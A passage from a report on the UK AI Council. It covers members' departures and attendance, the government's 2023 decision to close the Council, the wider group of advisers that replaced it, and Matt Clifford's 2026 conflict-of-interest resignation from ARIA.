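Council members had regular access to the officials and ministers whose departments awarded contracts, which was a reason to keep a register of their interests. The scope for corruption was limited, since the Council had no budget or legal powers and awarded no contracts itself. Unpaid volunteers may also accept only so much paperwork, but the experts on comparable bodies seem to have tolerated a register well enough.

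The government's practice on conflicts of interest was changing as the Council closed. On 14 June 2023, a week before the Council's last meeting, Ian Hogarth, the new chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, became subject to an agreement that restricted the investments he could hold. The government later published its terms with a list of his interests. When Clifford became an adviser to the Prime Minister, he had to declare his own interests and those of close family members, under conditions that the government also published. Both men had nothing to declare under the heading for procurements, where Warner would have had several contracts to list.

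## Who left, who joined and how the membership ended

By the Council's last meeting, in June 2023, five of its 22 members from 2019 had left and three people had joined. Ministers announced the founding members in a press release, but most later changes can be seen only from names appearing in the minutes or disappearing from them.

### Departures and arrivals

Mustafa Suleyman and Alice Webb were the first members to leave. In March 2020 the AI Council listed apologies from both, with Webb still at the BBC and Suleyman now at Google instead of DeepMind. Neither name is in the June minutes, and the Council recorded no thanks or explanation there. Goldstaub may have told members about the departures at the Council's weekly meetings on the pandemic that spring, but the thirteen published sets of minutes don't cover those meetings.

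Only Kriti Sharma's departure has a recorded reason. At the first meeting, the minister presented her with the Prime Minister's Points of Light award for volunteers, according to the AI Council. She sent apologies for the next five meetings. In March 2021 Goldstaub confirmed that Sharma had stepped down "by mutual consent owing to other commitments" (AI Council, 2021). Goldstaub and the Office for AI had a duty to review whether members were engaged, so the phrase suggests that one of them had raised the subject with Sharma, though it may be only a courtesy.

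Adrian Joseph of BT and Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind joined at the same meeting. The previous December, the AI Council had noted that two new members would join, without naming them or describing how ministers had found them. Sharma was still listed as a member then, so Joseph and Ibrahim probably replaced Webb and Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind. Nobody from a broadcaster replaced Webb, nor did anyone from a charity replace Sharma.

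Alice Bentinck last appears in the minutes for September 2021, and Chris Bishop of Microsoft in those for September 2022. Both left during long gaps between published minutes, and the next minutes in each case do not mention them. Poor attendance is unlikely to be the reason Bentinck left, since she had come to six of her nine meetings, but Bishop had missed eight of his eleven.

Ottoline Leyser's status is the hardest to establish. She had succeeded Mark Walport as head of UKRI, and she attended four meetings as an observer between March 2021 and April 2022. In September 2022 the AI Council listed her under apologies, which might mean that she had become a member, but a year earlier it had listed an absent observer there too. The AI Council (2023) listed her as a member in April 2023 and again in June.

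The UK government never added Leyser to its web page about the Council, which names 19 members. Bishop is missing from that page too, so officials probably edited it after he left. They may have forgotten to add Leyser, or ministers may never have formally appointed her. The secretariat did make mistakes, such as listing Neil Lawrence under Sheffield in June 2020, three months after listing him under Cambridge.

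### Who attended

The rules required members to attend most meetings and at least two a year. The table counts attendance at the thirteen meetings with published minutes, including the informal one in December 2019.

| Meetings attended | Members | Period on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 13 | Clarke, Dunscombe, Goldstaub, Hall | Throughout |
| 12 of 13 | Hodgson, Jennings | Throughout |
| 11 of 13 | Burnap, Lawrence, Tisné | Throughout |
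| 10 of 13 | Lakhani, O'Neill | Throughout |
| 9 of 13 | Craig, Lane, Warner | Throughout |
| 8 of 13 | Cairns, Walport | Throughout |
| 3 of 13 | Smith | Throughout |
| 7 of 7 | Joseph | From March 2021 |
| 5 of 7 | Ibrahim | From March 2021 |
| 2 of 2 | Leyser | From April 2023 |
| 6 of 9 | Bentinck | To September 2021 |
| 3 of 11 | Bishop | To September 2022 |
| 1 of 6 | Sharma | To December 2020 |
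| 1 of 3 | Webb | To March 2020 |
| 0 of 3 | Suleyman | To March 2020 |

Five of the 25 people attended fewer than half of their meetings, and four of those five left early. The fifth, Adrian Smith, head of the Alan Turing Institute, stayed to the end but reached the minimum of two meetings a year only in 2021. The rules contained no procedure for removing him, but ministers could have let his first term lapse when it ended in 2022. They may have thought it worth keeping him on the list even if he rarely came. But he could not send a deputy, so the Council mostly went without his advice.

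Average attendance across the thirteen meetings was about three-quarters. It was two-thirds at the first three meetings, which were in London, and rose to about five-sixths at the six online meetings from June 2020 to September 2021. Attendance was highest in March and May 2021, when 19 of 21 members were present and officials were drafting the national AI strategy. It then fell back to two-thirds. Only 11 of 20 members attended in April 2022, when the meeting was scheduled for one hour (AI Council, 2022), compared with three hours for the first meeting.

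There are minutes for only two meetings in 2022, so a member had to attend both to meet the minimum. Eleven of the 20 members did, four attended one, and Bishop, Smith, Marc Warner, Ann Cairns and Martin Tisné attended neither. On a strict reading, nine members broke the rule that year, though it would be harsh to blame them when the Council was meeting half as often as it should have.

These counts could change if more minutes were found. The Council was due to meet quarterly, yet no minutes are public for the months between September 2021 and April 2022, or between September 2022 and April 2023. The informal discussion of the AI Action Plan in April 2022 has no published minutes either. The September 2021 minutes are headed "Minutes of the previous meeting", so officials probably took them from the papers for a later meeting, which could have been the one in April 2022 or another with no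 public record. Missing minutes would be unlikely to bring the members with the lowest counts up to a majority of meetings. Smith would have needed to attend eight more without missing any.

### The members in June 2023

The count below places each member by their current post or, if they had left it, their last one.

| Group | May 2019 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| University | 6 | 7 |
| Public or research body | 6 | 5 |
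| Large company | 4 | 4 |
| Start-up or investor | 4 | 3 |
| Charity or philanthropy | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 20 |

The balance of the membership had barely changed. The council had one more university member because Claire Craig had moved to Oxford. Women still held half the places, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland still had one academic each. No member came from a trade union or consumer body, although ministers had filled at least two seats since 2019.

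Four of the 20 no longer held the post under which the AI Council listed them: Cairns (Mastercard), Paul Clarke (Ocado), Patricia Hodgson (the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation) and Walport (UKRI). They could stay because ministers had appointed them as individuals. Clarke had left Ocado by December 2020 but came to every meeting for the next two and a half years. He no longer had an employer's interests to consider, which was useful on a committee with no register of interests, but a former executive's knowledge of a company goes out of date. Of the four members counted under large companies, only Joseph and Ibrahim still worked for one.

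Ministers did not very consistently apply the principle that members were appointed as individuals. When Suleyman left, they invited someone else from DeepMind. Walport kept his seat after leaving UKRI, and his successor there joined the Council, first as an observer and then as a member, so the funder's past and present heads sat on it together. Ministers seem to have wanted certain organisations represented regardless of the principle.

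### Why the government closed the Council

At the last meeting, the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, told members that their terms would soon end. The UK government repeated this in a public notice on 7 July 2023 and cited the rule that members served for up to three years.

The dates don't fit this explanation well. The 17 remaining founding members had served just over four years, or three years and nine months counting from the first meeting. Either way, their first terms had ended in 2022, and a full second term, which the rules allowed, would have lasted until 2025. Joseph and Ibrahim had served two years and three months, so they had about nine months of their first terms left.

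Ministers probably decided to close the Council for other reasons and used the term limit as a polite way to announce it. The government's account could still be correct if ministers renewed the founders for only one year in 2022 and gave the newcomers shorter terms that ended at the same time. They could have done so because three years was a maximum, but nothing published shows that they did.

The government had signalled those reasons in its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, where it promised to "review the role of the AI Council" and consider how best to bring in expertise. The July notice quotes the promise but doesn't report what any review found. Members had discussed the Council's future in September 2021. The government had by then completed the commitments in the AI Sector Deal and was about to publish its national AI strategy, so much of the work ministers had set the Council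 up to do was finished.

The official reason for the change was flexibility. Blake Bower, a director at the new science and technology department (DSIT), told the last meeting that the department would ask experts from across technology, including council members, to advise on AI and other subjects as issues arose. This is a reasonable way to get specialist advice, since few of the 20 members could have contributed much on semiconductors, for example. Scully later added that a wider group would make the advice more diverse.

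Members heard the plan after ministers had decided to end the Council, so they could comment only on its replacement. They asked for an arrangement that was agile and collaborative, looked ahead to future developments, drew on a range of backgrounds and gave the government "critical challenge". A pool of individual advisers can be agile and varied, but it is less suited to challenge because officials choose whom to ask and what to ask about. Advisers consulted one at a time also cannot develop ideas together, as Council members did when they came up with the AI Roadmap in a meeting.

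### The call to dissolve it

Eight days before the last meeting, the former party leaders Blair and Hague (2023) had urged the government, in *A New National Purpose*, to dissolve the Council. They argued that the government's advisers had missed the most important development in AI. They wrote that neither the transformer, the design behind modern language models, nor its use in those models had come up through official channels until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They thought the best expertise was now in the leading technology companies and wanted ministers to seek more advice there and rely less on senior professors.

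The Council's minutes partly support this criticism. None of the eleven sets before April 2023 mentions language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the next minuted meeting was five months later. The minutes are short summaries, so members may well have discussed the subject without officials writing it down. But by 2023 Ibrahim was the only member listed under a company building the most advanced models, and she missed both meetings that year.

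One weakness of the proposed remedy was that the companies with the most expertise also had the most at stake in how Britain regulated AI. Blair and Hague partly recognised this, writing elsewhere in the report that the government needed "non-conflicting expertise" of its own. They also suggested a panel of outside experts, modelled on an American one that publishes its answers. This would have been more open than the pool the department planned.

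Carter's *UK Gov Establishing “Wider Group of Expertise” In Lieu of AI Council* mentions the report in covering the closure, but the report seems unlikely to have caused the closure. Eight days is a short time to close a committee and plan its replacement, and the government had promised its review in March. The report may have made an existing decision easier to defend.

### The wider group of advisers

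In July 2023 the department said it was setting up the promised group and would go on drawing on former Council members, but it is doubtful that the group ever met. On 17 October Wendy Hall told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that she had had no official role since the Council closed and was getting no regular updates on AI policy. She thought she was still the government's AI Skills Champion, but nobody had told her either way. She said that no independent advisory board was taking the issue to government, and that she would bring back an AI council to "hold the Government's feet to the fire on our national strategy" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She admitted that she would say that, and added that the new council could have different members.

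Nine days later, and four months after the last meeting, Scully told Parliament that DSIT "will be establishing" the group and that all the Council's members had been invited to join. He was also asked whether the AI taskforce included any Council members, but did not answer. The government appears not to have published a list of the group's members, its terms of reference or any minutes. Officials may have telephoned individual experts when they needed them, which would be consistent with the plan, but nobody outside government could tell whom they called.

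In September 2023 the government treated a sister body the same way, closing the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had eight members and Lawrence as interim chair. The board had been recruited more openly than the AI Council, and its closure meant that Lawrence had lost two advisory seats in three months. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* quotes him as saying that "there was no conversation with me" beforehand. Another member said officials had told the board that they would in future contact a specific expert from a pool. Officials were not using the public appointments process to fill the pool.

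### Where advice came from afterwards

The government put most of its effort into the Foundation Model Taskforce, which employed its own researchers. For outside advice, ministers relied heavily on one person, Matt Clifford, Bentinck's co-founder at Entrepreneur First. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk science, since July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. In 2023 he helped to build the taskforce and was the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He appeared before MPs in that role (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He then advised the next prime minister, Keir Starmer, and wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in early 2025. Research Live's *Government’s AI adviser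 to depart for personal reasons* reported that he planned to leave his post as Starmer's adviser at the end of July 2025, after a year, because a family member was ill. He stayed on at ARIA.

One adviser can work much faster than 20 people who meet every few months, and Clifford produced a plan within a year. But he had no fellow members to disagree with him and no secretariat publishing minutes of his advice.

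His interests became a public issue in September 2026. On 2 September he announced that he was joining Anthropic, the American AI company, to lead its work with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, which held a commercial licence with Anthropic. Officials had known about the job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, including his withdrawal from decisions that might benefit the company, the science minister later told MPs (McDonald, 2026). Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

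Two days later, Clifford decided to resign. He said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work, while The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026). Nobody alleged that he had acted improperly. He agreed to stay until 6 November, and the department barred new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic for those two months.

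Clifford had left his advisory post the year before, so the conflict concerned his control of a public funder. Because he had announced the job, MPs could question it within days, and the minister then had to explain how officials had assessed it. MPs had no similar chance to ask about Warner and Faculty's contracts.

The government has since returned to using committees, but with different rules about who holds a seat. The UK government's *AI Energy Council* lists only organisations as attendees, among them Google, Microsoft and the National Grid. A panel on responsible AI, which first met on 2 March 2026, is closer to the old Council. It has an independent chair, Jeni Tennison of the campaign group Connected by Data, and 14 members, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*. Lawrence is the only one of them who sat on the AI Council. The panel's remit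 is narrower, mostly covering how government itself develops and uses AI, but its membership is broader. It includes the Trades Union Congress's policy lead on AI, the founder of the parents' website Mumsnet, and the Local Government Association, which holds its seat as an organisation.
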